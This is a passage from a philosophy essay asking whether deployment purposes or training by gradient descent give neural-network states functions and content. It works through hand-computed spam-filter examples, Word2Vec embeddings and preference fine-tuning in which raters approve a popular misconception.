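The first requirement is the hardest for deployment functions to meet. Williams's definition, like Cummins's account of causal-role functions, refers to what a component contributes, so it has the same difficulty accounting for malfunction. Williams replies that the system is genuinely supposed to behave in a certain way, so a component that fails to make its "characteristic contribution" is malfunctioning.

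This works for occasional errors. Suppose M is strong for 1,000 messages in a month, of which 950 ask for money and 50 are newsletters about coin collecting. M helps the filter because it usually occurs with requests for money, and this gives it a function that it can fail to perform on a particular newsletter. The filter's purpose also helps with the disjunction problem. Responding to coin newsletters does nothing to keep out spam, so it isn't part of M's contribution. Without that purpose, one could say that M means *a request for money or a coin newsletter* and is never wrong.

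A permanent failure is harder to explain. Suppose a fault occurs while someone is copying the filter to a new computer, and M is never strong in the damaged copy, whatever the message. M now contributes nothing there. We can still call it faulty by comparing it with M in the original, but then its function depends on what an earlier version did, so we are relying on history again, even if it isn't the history of training. If every copy has the fault, then M, like the leaky floats, has no characteristic contribution at present.

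The system's purpose also doesn't settle what its components ought to do. If the minerals never form in a batch of Roman concrete and it crumbles, the concrete has failed at its purpose, but it contains no minerals that could have failed at anything. If a fuel gauge's needle sticks on the first day, the needle itself has failed, because the designer meant that particular part to move. The engineers' purpose for a network requires only that it block spam, and another network might do that without any pattern like M.

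The definition may also give functions to too many things. Suppose the marks on a fuel gauge's dial are slightly out of place, and a spot of corrosion happens to add just enough resistance to the circuit to correct every reading. The corrosion contributes to showing the fuel level by adding resistance, so by Williams's definition that is its function. A mechanic would more likely call it a fault that happens to help. Williams could say that corrosion isn't a component, but it is hard to see how he could exclude it for being unintended, since nobody intended M to be there either.

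His account of misrepresentation also needs a small correction. He says that a component misrepresents when it has the function of carrying information about something but fails to carry it. But a component can fail in this way without misrepresenting anything. If a fuel gauge is stuck at "full" and the tank happens to be full, the gauge carries no information about the petrol, yet its reading is true. The correction is to use the function only to determine the content, and then to compare that content with the facts.

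### Whose purpose counts?

Williams's definition mentions designing, deploying and using, and different people may do these things for different reasons. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) points out that the training objective may differ from the deployment objective, the aims of the institution involved and what users intend.

Suppose the email company lets advertisers pay to have their messages delivered, and so uses the filter to block only unpaid advertisements. Its users want to block all advertisements. A state inside the filter is strong for unpaid advertisements and weak for everything else, including paid ones. It contributes to the company's purpose by carrying information about unpaid advertisements and, less well, to the users' purpose by carrying information about advertisements in general. When a paid advertisement arrives, the state is weak. The state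 is accurate if its content comes from the company's purpose, because the message is not an unpaid advertisement, but false if its content comes from the users' purpose, because the message is still an advertisement.

Some theories of artefacts would settle whose purposes count. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes some on which the designers' intentions determine an artefact's function and others on which its users' practices and goals do. Both views have problems. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, argues that the common view, on which function depends on the maker's intentions, is fatally flawed. But if any user's purpose counts, a chatbot that a swindler uses to write fraudulent letters has the deployment function of writing them, and it malfunctions when it refuses.

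That last result is tolerable if functions are always relative to somebody's purpose. A getaway car that stalls has failed as a getaway car, even if stalling helps the police. Williams could say the same about the chatbot, and could say that the state in the spam filter is accurate relative to the company's purpose and inaccurate relative to the users'. The same was true of the coin detector in Panama when its factory and its new owner had different purposes. On this view, there may be no single answer to what a state represents.

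People who disagree about a system's purpose may disagree about whether an output was a success, but they can still agree about the content of most of the states that led to it. For example, another pattern in the filter might carry information about whether a message is in French. The company and its users disagree about which messages should arrive, but this pattern helps both of them in the same way, so it has the same content relative to either purpose.

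### The same invoice on Monday and Tuesday

If present use determines content, a new use can change a state's content without changing the network. Suppose another pattern in the filter, S, is strong for almost every message about a payment, and helps to block spam by carrying information about swindles. When a plumber's genuine invoice arrives, S is strong but false, because the plumber isn't a swindler. An accountant then notices that the filter catches nearly every message about payments, and starts using a copy of it to collect invoices. In the copy, S contributes by carrying information about payments. The plumber's invoice makes S exactly as strong there as in the original, but S is now true because the invoice is about a payment.

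For a coin detector or a relabelled speedometer, a change like this is unremarkable. It could be made less abrupt by requiring a new use to become established first. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on law and generative AI, discusses the legal philosopher Kenneth Ehrenberg's distinction between "design function" and "use function". It notes that even theorists who more or less equate an artefact's proper function with its design function accept that use can change what the artefact is over time. But if S's content changed only gradually, there would be a period in which nobody could say whether the plumber's invoice made it false. Dennett's view at least avoids this problem, because it holds that the decision of the franchise holder in Panama gave the detector its new job at once.

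The change is more troubling for Williams's third requirement. A researcher who reported on Monday that S represents swindles would have to report something different about the accountant's copy on Tuesday, although no experiment on the network could tell the two copies apart. Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Content that depends on use helps explain why the filter failed its owner when it blocked the plumber. It can't help explain why S was strong or how S affected the later layers, because those facts were the same on both days.

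Researchers are also interested in states that serve nobody's purpose. The Pioneer Centre for AI's *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme in which Williams takes part, treats the role of user and designer intentions in shaping components' functions as an open question. It also suggests that identifying what AI models represent could uncover hidden biases in them, which would be useful in areas such as healthcare. For example, a hospital tool for deciding who needs a scan might have an internal state that tracks how wealthy a patient's neighbourhood is, and might recommend fewer scans for patients from poor areas because doctors in the training records ordered fewer. The hospital wants to find illness, and this state makes the tool worse at it. The hospital's purpose therefore gives the state no deployment function, and so no content from that source, though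 a researcher looking for bias would want to say that the tool represents patients' wealth.

Williams could reply that the researcher only needs to say that the state carries information about wealth, which it can do without having a function. That is enough to detect the bias, but it doesn't justify saying that the state is *wrong* about a patient with no money who lives at a wealthy address. If the state can be wrong about her, the standard must come from somewhere other than the hospital's purpose, and the obvious candidate is the training that produced the state.

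## Does gradient descent select in the way functions require?

If training gave the hospital tool's state the function of tracking wealth, the state would be wrong about the patient with no money at the wealthy address, whatever the hospital wanted. But a process can change a machine without giving its parts functions. If a power surge altered a network's weights, nobody would say that the new weights were *for* anything. On selected-effect theories, functions come from selection, so gradient descent can give a state a function only if it is selection, or something close enough to it.

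### What selection has to explain

Zebras' stripes deter biting flies. Biologists who call this the function of the stripes mean to explain why zebras have them. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, points out that such an explanation looks odd, since an effect of the stripes can't have caused them. Selection removes the oddity because earlier stripes deterred flies, so striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones, which is why there are striped zebras now. Because of this history, stripes that deter nothing still have the function, just as a heart that stops beating still has its own.

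A thing can persist because of its effects without having those effects as its function, as the man gripping the live pole showed. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, recalls a similar case from Christopher Boorse, in which a laboratory hose leaks poisonous gas and knocks out every scientist who tries to repair it. Knocking out scientists is not the leak's function, because nothing selected this leak over another leak or over an intact hose.

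Older versions of the theory also required copying, which would exclude most of what happens in training, since weights and activations don't reproduce. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, relies instead on differential retention, in which some items last longer than others because of what they do. Neurons don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of how they connect. Similarly, if a piercing cry brings an infant's father sooner than a soft one, the habit of crying piercingly may outlast the habit of crying softly.

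If functions don't require copying, a theory needs another condition to avoid assigning them too widely. On a beach, soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, yet a rock's hardness has no function, and a rock that erodes has not malfunctioned. Garson first replied that selection needs a population, whose members affect one another's chances, and that rocks on a beach don't. His critics then imagined rocks in a tumbler, which grind one another down. In the 2024 paper, Garson therefore tightens the definition. A population is now a collection of individuals of the same type that use common resources and, by doing so, affect one another's ability to use them, and therefore one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Animals around a water hole meet this condition, whether they push each other aside or join forces to drive off another species. Rocks in a tumbler don't meet it, because they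 don't use up any resources.

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, requires less. Suppose someone in an experiment earns points for pressing the F key whenever a certain picture appears, and comes to press it reliably. The pressing has what Shea calls a stabilised function, because its past results explain why this person now tends to do it. An output can acquire such a function through natural selection, through learning, or by helping an organism to stay alive. Learning by a single individual is enough, "irrespective of any history of selection", so no population is necessary. Only the clause about staying alive mentions organisms, so the definition doesn't exclude networks. But stabilised functions belong to the outputs of whole systems, not to their components, and accidental successes don't create them.

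### Training two weights

A network small enough to follow by hand shows which of these conditions training meets. Let the spam filter have just two inputs. The input x1 is 1 if a message asks for money and 0 if it doesn't, and x2 is 1 if the subject line says "urgent" and 0 otherwise. The filter computes

output = w1·x1 + w2·x2
loss = ½ × (output − target)²

The slope of the loss for w1 is (output − target) × x1, and for w2 it is (output − target) × x2. The step size, or learning rate, is 0.1. The only training example is a spam message that asks for money and says "urgent", so the input is (1, 1) and the target is 1.

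| Step | Weights, starting at (0, 0) | Output | Weights, starting at (0.6, 0) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | (0.64, 0.04) | 0.68 |
| 2 | (0.18, 0.18) | 0.36 | (0.672, 0.072) | 0.744 |
| In the limit | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 1 |

Each step removes a fifth of the remaining shortfall, so after twenty steps about 1% is left. The weights changed as they did because of their effect on the loss. If the target had been −1, the same program would have made both weights negative.

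But there was only one network throughout, so the program never compared networks and discarded the worse ones. Training also did not favour one input over the other. Because x1 and x2 are both 1, the two slopes are equal at every step, so both weights rise by the same amount and any initial gap between them remains. In the network with final weights (0.8, 0.2), three quarters of w1 was there before training began, so someone who saw only the final weights might wrongly conclude that the network had learned to rely on requests for money four times as heavily as on urgency.

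The phrase "kept because of what it did" also fits the early steps badly. When w1 is 0 it contributes nothing to the output, so the program raises it because of what an increase would do, not because of anything it has done. The new value, 0.1, lasts for one step before 0.18 replaces it. Something more like retention begins when the output nears 1. The slopes are then almost zero, so the weights stay where they are, and if a disturbance moves them to (0.7, 0.5), making the output 1.2, the next step moves them back to (0.68, 0.48).

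### A search with rivals

An evolutionary search trains networks differently. The program starts with several networks, scores each of them, discards the worst and fills the empty places with slightly altered copies of the best. Suppose it has room for four versions of the two-weight filter:

| Weights | Output for (1, 1) | Loss | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | Discards it |
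| (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0.08 | Discards it |
| (0.3, 0.9) | 1.2 | 0.02 | Keeps and copies it |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.9 | 0.005 | Keeps and copies it |

This meets even Garson's tightened definition. The networks are of one type and share a limited resource, the four places. A network that fills two of them with itself and its copy leaves fewer for the rest. If descendants of (0.5, 0.4) take over, they are there because their ancestors' outputs were closer to the target than their rivals' were.

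But the search, like gradient descent, has no basis for favoring either input. Networks with weights (0.5, 0.5), (0.8, 0.2) and (0, 1) all have zero loss on the only training message, so the scoring doesn't distinguish a filter that relies on both signs from one that relies only on "urgent". The tie comes from the training data, so adding rival networks doesn't break it.

### How far the two procedures agree

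Whether it matters which procedure built a network depends partly on how different they are. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, prove that a simple kind of evolutionary training amounts, on average, to gradient descent. Their procedure uses one network and never computes a slope:

1. Add a small random number to every weight. The numbers have mean zero and standard deviation σ.
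2. If the loss has not risen, keep the change.
3. If the loss has risen by an amount ΔU, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means a stricter rule. Otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Repeat.

Uphill changes are less likely to survive than downhill ones, so the weights drift downhill. For very small mutations, the average movement of each weight per proposal is

average change = −(βσ²/2) × slope of the loss for that weight

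This is the rule for gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, but only the average over many runs follows gradient descent's smooth path, because each run also wanders at random. With σ = 0.01 and β = 20, the learning rate is 0.001, so a hundred proposals move the two-weight filter about as far, on average, as one step in the table above. In a single run, the random scatter in each weight over those hundred proposals would be about 0.1, as large as the average movement.

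If the program accepts no uphill changes (an infinite β), the path still leads downhill on average, but its speed no longer depends on the steepness of the slope. The proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture. In simulations, Whitelam and colleagues also found the correspondence for mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

Gradient descent does on average what mutation and selection do, but this doesn't establish that it is a form of selection. The proof covers a single network that a program alters and sometimes restores, and Whitelam and colleagues stress that "a population of individuals is not required". They add that more elaborate schemes, such as those that mutate populations of communicating networks, don't correspond to simple gradient descent. So the result connects gradient descent to the version of evolutionary training that looks least like natural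 selection. It seems fair to say that the old and altered weights in this procedure briefly compete for a single place, but gradient descent calculates the change from the slope without trying out an alternative.

The other difficulty is that a selected-effect function depends on how a thing came about, and two different processes can follow the same path. A locksmith can measure a lock and cut a key to fit, or cut a thousand keys at random and keep the one that turns. The two keys may be identical, but only the second was selected over rivals. The proof does rule out the idea that gradient descent and evolutionary training are too different for anything about one to apply to the other.

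### Adjustment without a population

In *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022), Kaznatcheev and Kording find selection in the research field rather than in the training of a network. The methods in each year's conference papers vary, later papers inherit them, and some methods spread while others die out. They compare training to the development of a body. Genes don't specify the position of each blood vessel. Vessels grow in response to signals from tissue that needs oxygen, so a vessel in someone's left thumb is there because the thumb needed blood, not because it outlived other vessels. In the same way, backpropagation, the usual method of computing the slopes, fits the weights to the training examples. Kaznatcheev and Kording wanted to explain why deep learning works so well, not to say what has a function, so their classification is at most a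 useful analogy here.

If they are right, a network's states could still have functions derived from gradient descent. Engineers go on using gradient descent because it has produced networks with a low loss, so producing such networks is plausibly its function, and by Millikan's derivation condition its products would inherit functions from it. The philosopher Brandon Conley recommends this account for synapses, the connections between neurons. Garson accepts that there are derived functions but doubts that they are enough. An area of the brain that responds to written words might derive its function from a mechanism for recognising shapes, from one for communication, or from one that tracks any regularity at all, and it isn't clear how to choose. Shea makes the related point that in conditioning, a general learning mechanism gives a new association only the very general function of tracking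 something useful. M, the spam filter's pattern for requests for money, would derive the function of helping to lower the loss, but it is much less clear that it would derive the function of carrying information about requests for money.

### Retention because of effects

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that gradient descent does select in the way functions require. They propose that the function of a weight configuration is its role in minimising the loss during training. Configurations that reduce prediction error tend to persist, they argue, just as traits that improve fitness do. The main difference they see is that mutations are random, whereas training moves weights in the direction of lower loss. They think this is irrelevant to teleosemantics, because in both cases there is a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

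Goldstein and Levinstein are probably right about randomness. In the 2012 paper, Garson says that selection among synapses doesn't require the brain to have produced them at random, since the brain could still eliminate some of them afterwards. But he adds that the more directed their production is, the smaller the role left for elimination. Gradient descent is directed at every step, so the harder question for Goldstein and Levinstein is whether training eliminated anything.

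Garson dropped the requirement of copying because differential retention can explain why an item is there and allow it to fail, which is all that functions have to do. That is also a good argument for dropping the requirement of a population. The filter's two weights add up to 1 because that makes the output right, and if a fault later sets w1 to zero, the filter fails to do what explains its original weights. Accepting this needn't mean that the leak in the hose has a function. The leak lasts only because it disables anyone who might mend it, and it would last just as well if it leaked twice as much. But the filter's weights are corrected in both directions, according to how well the filter does.

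A marble in a bowl poses a problem for this argument. It rolls down the slope, settles at the bottom and returns there if someone nudges it. The comparison is close because Whitelam and colleagues themselves treat a network's weights as the position of a particle and the loss as the landscape it moves through. If being held in place by feedback were enough to give a state a function, the marble's position would have the function of keeping the marble low, and a marble stuck halfway up the side would be malfunctioning.

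Shea can answer that stabilised functions belong to outputs that a system has learned to produce, and the marble produces no outputs and learns nothing. The filter does produce an output, and the loss measures how good it was. Shea also allows an outcome *near* the target to strengthen a disposition. This matters because the filter's output never reaches exactly 1, so all of its training consists of near misses.

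Fine-tuning a language model on ratings plainly stabilises its behaviour by feedback, as in the key-pressing experiment. Pre-training seems to do the same, because the model makes its own predictions and the errors in them change its weights. This case is less obvious because the model learns to continue text as people have continued it, which looks like imitation, and Shea holds that a habit someone picks up merely by watching others is not stabilised by feedback.

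### When weights compete

Training may also involve more of the selection that the stricter view requires than the two-weight filter suggests. Garson distinguishes two ways in which activity can shape the brain. In neural construction, a connection grows stronger because the cells it joins are often active together, regardless of what happens to other connections. This creates no new functions and at best amplifies existing ones. In neural selection, connections affect one another's survival.

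His main example of neural selection comes from experiments in the 1960s in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed. Most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye. But kittens that grew up in the dark kept largely normal connections from both eyes, so disuse can't explain the loss. The open eye's connections had displaced the closed eye's, possibly by taking up a growth substance that both needed.

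Training on a single message resembles construction, because both weights grow and neither displaces the other. We can add a second training message that says "urgent", doesn't ask for money and isn't spam, so its input is (0, 1) and its target is 0. If the program alternates between the two messages, starting from weights of (0, 0), both weights rise at first, and after eight rounds w1 is about 0.46 and w2 about 0.27. Then w2 starts to fall while w1 keeps rising, and after a hundred rounds they are close to (0.99, 0.01).

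The weight for money, w1, has displaced the weight for urgency, w2. We can check this with a test suggested by the kitten experiment, in which we disconnect x1 and repeat the training. The filter then receives only the word "urgent", with targets alternating between 1 and 0, and w2 settles around 0.5. So w2 falls to zero only when the filter can also use x1, which predicts the targets better.

This comes close to Garson's definition of selection. The weights are items of one type, and they draw on a common resource, the remaining error, since any error that one weight removes can no longer drive changes in the other. The match is imperfect because a weight of 0.01 is still in the network, and training could strengthen it again. But Garson's examples of neural selection include a model in which unsuccessful synapses merely weaken, so he can hardly require that they be eliminated. If weakening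 is enough, gradient descent selects among the parts of a network when the training examples make those parts compete, and not otherwise.

Competition is clearer among outputs, because a language model divides a total probability of 1 among all the possible next words. Goldstein and Levinstein use the opening of *Anna Karenina*, in which every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. When training raises the probability of "way" after "its own", the probabilities of other words have to fall. In Garson's terms, training has differentially reinforced one response over others. He holds that such reinforcement gives a behaviour a function even if all the underlying synaptic changes are mere construction. He and Shea therefore agree, for different reasons, that a system's learned outputs can have functions.

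An internal state such as M could have a training function indirectly, because it contributed during training to an output that feedback was stabilising. Unlike a deployment function, this function would remain in the damaged copy of the filter, where M no longer contributes anything.

### What training leaves behind

Even if training confers functions, it doesn't confer them on everything in the finished network, because some weights keep their starting values. Suppose the filter starts at (0, 0.7), and its only training message asks for money without saying "urgent", so the input is (1, 0). The slope for w2 is zero at every step, so training moves w1 towards 1 and leaves w2 at 0.7. When an urgent message from the user's sister arrives later, the output is 0.7, and the filter may well block it. w2 now has a large effect on what the filter does, but it had no effect on the output during training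 and has no training function.

Other features accompany useful ones, as the heart's thumping accompanies its pumping. If messages that ask for money also tend to be long, the strength of M will carry some information about length. If no later part of the network uses that information, it never helped to lower the loss, and training did not retain M for carrying it. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the related worry that a probe may find information in a network's activations that the network doesn't use.

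Regularisation, which covers various ways of keeping a network from fitting its training examples too closely, also affects the weights. A common method is to add a penalty for large weights to the loss. If the penalty is 0.05 × (w1² + w2²), and the filter trains on its original message from (0.6, 0), the gap between the weights slowly closes and both approach 0.476. Training explains why the filter now relies equally on money and urgency, since equal weights incur the smallest penalty for a given output. But equal reliance didn't improve the answers, and the output is slightly worse, at 0.952 instead of 1.

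This creates a small problem for Goldstein and Levinstein's proposal. If "the loss" includes the penalty, then being small helps to minimise it, and every weight has the function of being small. Their proposal should count only the part of the loss that measures how far the outputs are from their targets.

A useful feature can also disappear. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 9 + 5 is 2. The network first memorised its training examples, scoring 100% on them and poorly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it had acquired a general method that treats numbers as positions on a circle. It then lost the parts that had done the memorising. Those parts had lowered the loss for a long time, so they can't have been removed because they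 were useless from the start. If a penalty on large weights removed them once the general method had made them redundant, this is about as close as gradient descent comes to one mechanism outlasting another because of what each does.

### How to tell what kept a state

The usual test of whether a network uses a state is to change the state and see whether the output changes. Goldstein and Levinstein rely on tests of this kind to show that a network uses the information a probe has found. But these tests examine only the finished network. The leftover weight of 0.7 would pass, since changing it changes the output for every urgent message. Showing that M was retained *for* carrying information about requests for money requires evidence about M's past.

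Copies of the network saved during training would supply some evidence. If M was retained for this information, then removing the information from M in those earlier copies should raise the loss on the training messages, and the weights that produce M should have been growing, or holding steady against disturbance, because the information lowered that loss. One can check this directly by computing from the gradients how much of the push on those weights came from messages that ask for money, and how much came from a penalty or from other messages.

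Retraining helps to identify leftovers. When the two-weight filter trains on its original message, the sum of its weights always approaches 1, wherever they start, while their difference keeps its starting value. Training therefore determines the sum but not the difference. If something like M reappears from many random starting points, it is unlikely to be an accident of one of them. If it appears only when training includes a penalty, the penalty probably explains it.

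A more direct test would make the information unhelpful for detecting spam. Engineers could retrain the filter from the same starting weights on messages in which requests for money are no more common in spam than in other mail. If M formed because it carried information about such requests, it should now fail to form, or form much more weakly. Training the finished filter further on those messages would be less decisive. Later layers might stop using M while M remained, because without a penalty, training need not remove an unused state.

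None of these tests can distinguish between signs that always occurred together in training. In the original two-weight example, requests for money always came with the word "urgent", and both weights rose because raising them lowered the loss. A record of every step would show that training retained the filter's response to the pair because of its effect, but it would give no evidence that the response was for one sign rather than the other.

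## What would a function acquired in training make a state represent?

Requests for money and the word "urgent" both occur in the message itself, but a state might also represent something behind the message, such as what the sender wants. Suppose a playwright emails a friend a scene in which a character begs for money. M, the spam filter's pattern for such requests, becomes strong. The email contains the words of a request for money, but nobody is asking the friend for any. M is accurate if it represents the words and false if it represents what the sender wants. The two went together in training because most messages with such words came from somebody who wanted money.

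A state in a network that sorts photographs could represent a pattern of pixels or a dog. The frog raises the same question, because its brain state depends on both a pattern on the retina and something in front of the eye. On the consumer theory, the frog's state represents the fly because snapping feeds the frog only if a fly is there. To apply this theory to a trained network, we have to ask what made its outputs successful. A training program computes the loss from an output and a stored target, both inside the computer, so it isn't obvious that the network's state represents anything outside it.

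### Vectors for words

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that stands in for a word inside a program. Word2Vec, a method that researchers at Google published in 2013, learns such vectors from plain text. In one version, the network takes each word in turn and predicts which words occur within a few places of it. Every word has one vector, v, for its appearances in the middle, and another, u, for its appearances as a neighbour. The predicted probability of finding the neighbour n near the middle word m is

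P(n | m) = exp(u_n · v_m) ÷ (the sum of exp(u_w · v_m) over every word w in the vocabulary)

The dot means that the program multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The loss is the average of −log P(n | m) over all the neighbouring pairs in the text, though in practice the program uses a shortcut to avoid the long sum. For a single pair, gradient descent moves v_m in the direction

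u_n − (the average of all the neighbour vectors u_w, weighted by P(w | m))

Each training step pushes a word's vector towards the neighbour that occurred and away from the ones the network predicted. Suppose that in some text only three words occur near "frog": "pond" six times, "croak" three times and "tax" once. If the vectors are long enough to fit these figures, the pushes cancel out when the network gives the three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The average loss for "frog" is then about 0.90, whereas a vector that gave each neighbour a probability of one third would have a loss of about 1.10.

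According to the philosopher Fintan Mallory's analysis, the descriptive contents of word embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. (A state's descriptive content is what it represents as being the case, as opposed to what it directs something to do.) The vector for "frog" would then represent, roughly, that "pond" makes up six tenths of the words near "frog". This content can be false, which would be a mistake about the word rather than the animal. For example, if "frog" occurred only twice in the training text, its vector might still be close to its random starting values and predict "tax" far too often.

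The training loss supports Mallory's conclusion. If all the world's frogs left their ponds and nobody wrote about it, the vector would predict the text as well as before. If the frogs stayed but a bank named a savings account the Frog and newspapers wrote about the tax on it, the vector would predict the text poorly, although nothing had happened to any frog. Frogs' habits did influence the vector, because they influenced what people wrote, but the loss measured only how well the vector predicted the words.

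It is less clear whether the content concerns the words in the training text or English in general. If the text came entirely from a fishing magazine, the vector may be right about the magazine and wrong about English in general. A strict account of training functions would favour the magazine, since only the magazine affected the loss. In a post on formats of representation in language models, Mallory supposes that networks come to represent their training data or more general features of that data, which allows for both options.

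Neander's rule for the frog does not extend the vector's content from text to frogs' habits, because her rule is for choosing among things that a state has the function of responding to. The vector does respond to frogs' habits by responding to text about them, and never the other way round, but that doesn't give it the function of responding to those habits. The frog's ancestors ate because something edible was moving in front of them, whereas a frog in a pond could improve Word2Vec's predictions only if somebody wrote about it.

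### Two conditions for reaching the world

Large language models are much more complicated than Word2Vec, but they also turn words into vectors and learn by predicting text. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very clever octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways on neighbouring islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. The octopus has never encountered the things they discuss, such as coconuts, and the story suggests that its signals mean only what the castaways read into them.

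Coelho Mollo and Millière resist that conclusion for language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (circulated in April 2023, heavily revised and published in February 2026). They separate several things that people call grounding and say the one that matters is referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world that it is about. Linking a word to a mental image or to other words only connects representations to further representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks their problem is still unsolved.

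According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version, a system's internal states achieve referential grounding when they meet two conditions:

1. They stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world.
2. They have a history of selection that has given them the function of carrying this information.

The first condition is fairly easy to meet. What people write depends partly on how the world is, so text carries information about it. Most people, like language models, have never been near enriched uranium, but as Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, they can still think about it because of what others have told them. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, makes a similar comparison with human speakers. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises the concern that a model has access to truths about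 the world only through people, who can easily distort them. But distortion doesn't remove the connection between text and the world, just as a fuel gauge that reads a little high still carries information about how much petrol is left.

The second condition is harder to meet, as the octopus example shows. The octopus's learning helped it predict signals, so on Mallory's kind of analysis its states would be about signals. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply by distinguishing a model's proximate function, predicting the next word or word fragment, from any ultimate function it performs by doing so, which can involve the world. If the castaways keep using the octopus's advice about catapults only when the catapults work, some of its states might persist because they helped people throw coconuts, and whether a coconut flies doesn't depend on the statistics of telegraph signals.

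### When raters approve a false answer

They mainly argue that fine-tuning gives language models a history of this sort. In the June 2025 version, they describe a model that can already follow instructions. Judges compare pairs of its answers and pick the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. Developers then apply direct preference optimisation, which makes approved answers more probable and rejected ones less so. Internal states that help the model give truthful answers persist because they carry information about the world. A model that sometimes invents facts can have such states too, since a state's content depends on what training selected it for, not on how often it is right.

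The method's loss for one pair of answers, A approved and B rejected, is

loss = −log(1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βh)))

where h measures how far fine-tuning has shifted the model towards A:

h = log(odds of A over B now) − log(odds of A over B before fine-tuning)

The developers choose β, which controls how strongly they hold the model to its original behaviour. At the start of training, h is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and h reaches 10, the loss falls to about 0.31. These formulas have no term for the world, so it can affect the loss only by affecting which answer the judges call A.

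Suppose somebody asks a model what colour the blood in our veins is. The true answer is dark red, but the judges approve the answer that it is blue until it meets the air, because the veins in their own wrists look blue. Let K be a pattern of activations that, when strong for an answer, makes the model more likely to give it, and suppose fine-tuning kept K because it raised the probability of approved answers. K is strong for "blue", and whether that is an error depends on what K represents.

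| What K represents | K is strong for "blue" | What would count as an error |
|---|---|---|
| That people tend to write this | Accurate, if the claim is common in text | Being strong for something people rarely write |
| That the judges will think the answer true | Accurate | Being strong for "dark red", which these judges reject |
| That the answer is true | False | Being strong for any false answer, whoever approves it |

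If K represents whether answers are true, then K and the judges are both wrong about blood, and training has rewarded K's error. If K instead represents what the judges will think, only the judges are wrong.

The rewards given in training are a reason to think the state represents the judges' opinion rather than the truth. Suppose the judges compare 1,000 pairs of answers and pick the truer one 950 times. In the other 50, like the pair about blood, they share a popular misconception. A state that followed the truth would favour the approved answer in 950 pairs, whereas one that followed the judges' opinion would favour it in all 1,000. The frog's state misrepresents a pellet of dirt as food because dirt never nourished frogs. If it had, dirt would count as frog food. The false answers in the 50 pairs were rewarded, so by the same reasoning the state makes no error in favouring them. *Do LLMs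 Really Represent the World?* similarly concludes in its abstract that features of pre-trained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects representation towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and people's ratings.

This reasoning can be taken too far, however. Suppose that in ten of the 1,000 pairs a judge presses the wrong key. The fine-tuning program has access only to the key-presses, so a state that followed them would do better than one that followed the judges' opinions, by 1,000 to 990. By the same reasoning, K would then represent which answer the file marks as approved. But then a state that favoured the marked answer could never have been wrong during training, even when a judge pressed the wrong key, which would bring back Fodor's disjunction problem.

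There is a good reason not to take K to represent which keys the judges press. Slips of the finger follow no pattern, so K could not have predicted them unless the network memorised the individual pairs, and training can't have kept K for something it never did. Popular misconceptions do follow a pattern. For example, people write that blood in the veins is blue, and a network can learn from text that judges are likely to believe it. So the judges' opinion is a strong candidate for K's content where their mistakes are systematic and the network could have learned them. Where the judges look answers up and make only scattered mistakes, the network gains hardly anything by following their opinion instead of the truth, so the claim that K represents the truth is stronger.

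That makes the fine-tuning argument more convincing for some subjects than for others. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves limit it to domains in which the developers' preference data emphasised accuracy. How convincing it is may also vary between states in one model. A state that stands for Canberra when someone asks about Australia's capital might have led to answers the judges approved because they checked an atlas, while K led to some answers they approved because of their own misconceptions.

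An experimenter could test whether K follows opinion by changing the audience, for example by telling the model that haematologists, who study blood, will mark the answer. If K then became weaker for "blue" and stronger for "dark red", and shifted similarly for other misconceptions that specialists reject, it would be following what the audience is likely to believe. If K didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might be mistaken about blood or might be following the opinions of the judges who trained it, regardless of the prompt.

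Coelho Mollo and Millière assume that the judges rank answers solely for truthfulness. Real judges may also prefer answers that are polite or long. Even if they sincerely ranked answers only by whether they thought them true, this wouldn't determine K's content, because they can be wrong about blood. Adding that the judges *intend* to reward only true answers appeals to the teacher's intention again, which raises the objection that the content is borrowed from people.

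### Is fine-tuning too small a thing?

Grindrod grants that fine-tuning on human feedback could introduce functions that involve the world. But fine-tuning isn't why today's models are so impressive, and he finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" should determine whether a system's states are about anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states have content. Simple animals can have states with content, and a complicated system might produce impressive outputs without having any such states. A short procedure can give a system a new standard of success even if it barely changes what the system can do. This seems right, since on Dennett's view the coin detector got a new standard in Panama without any change to its mechanism.

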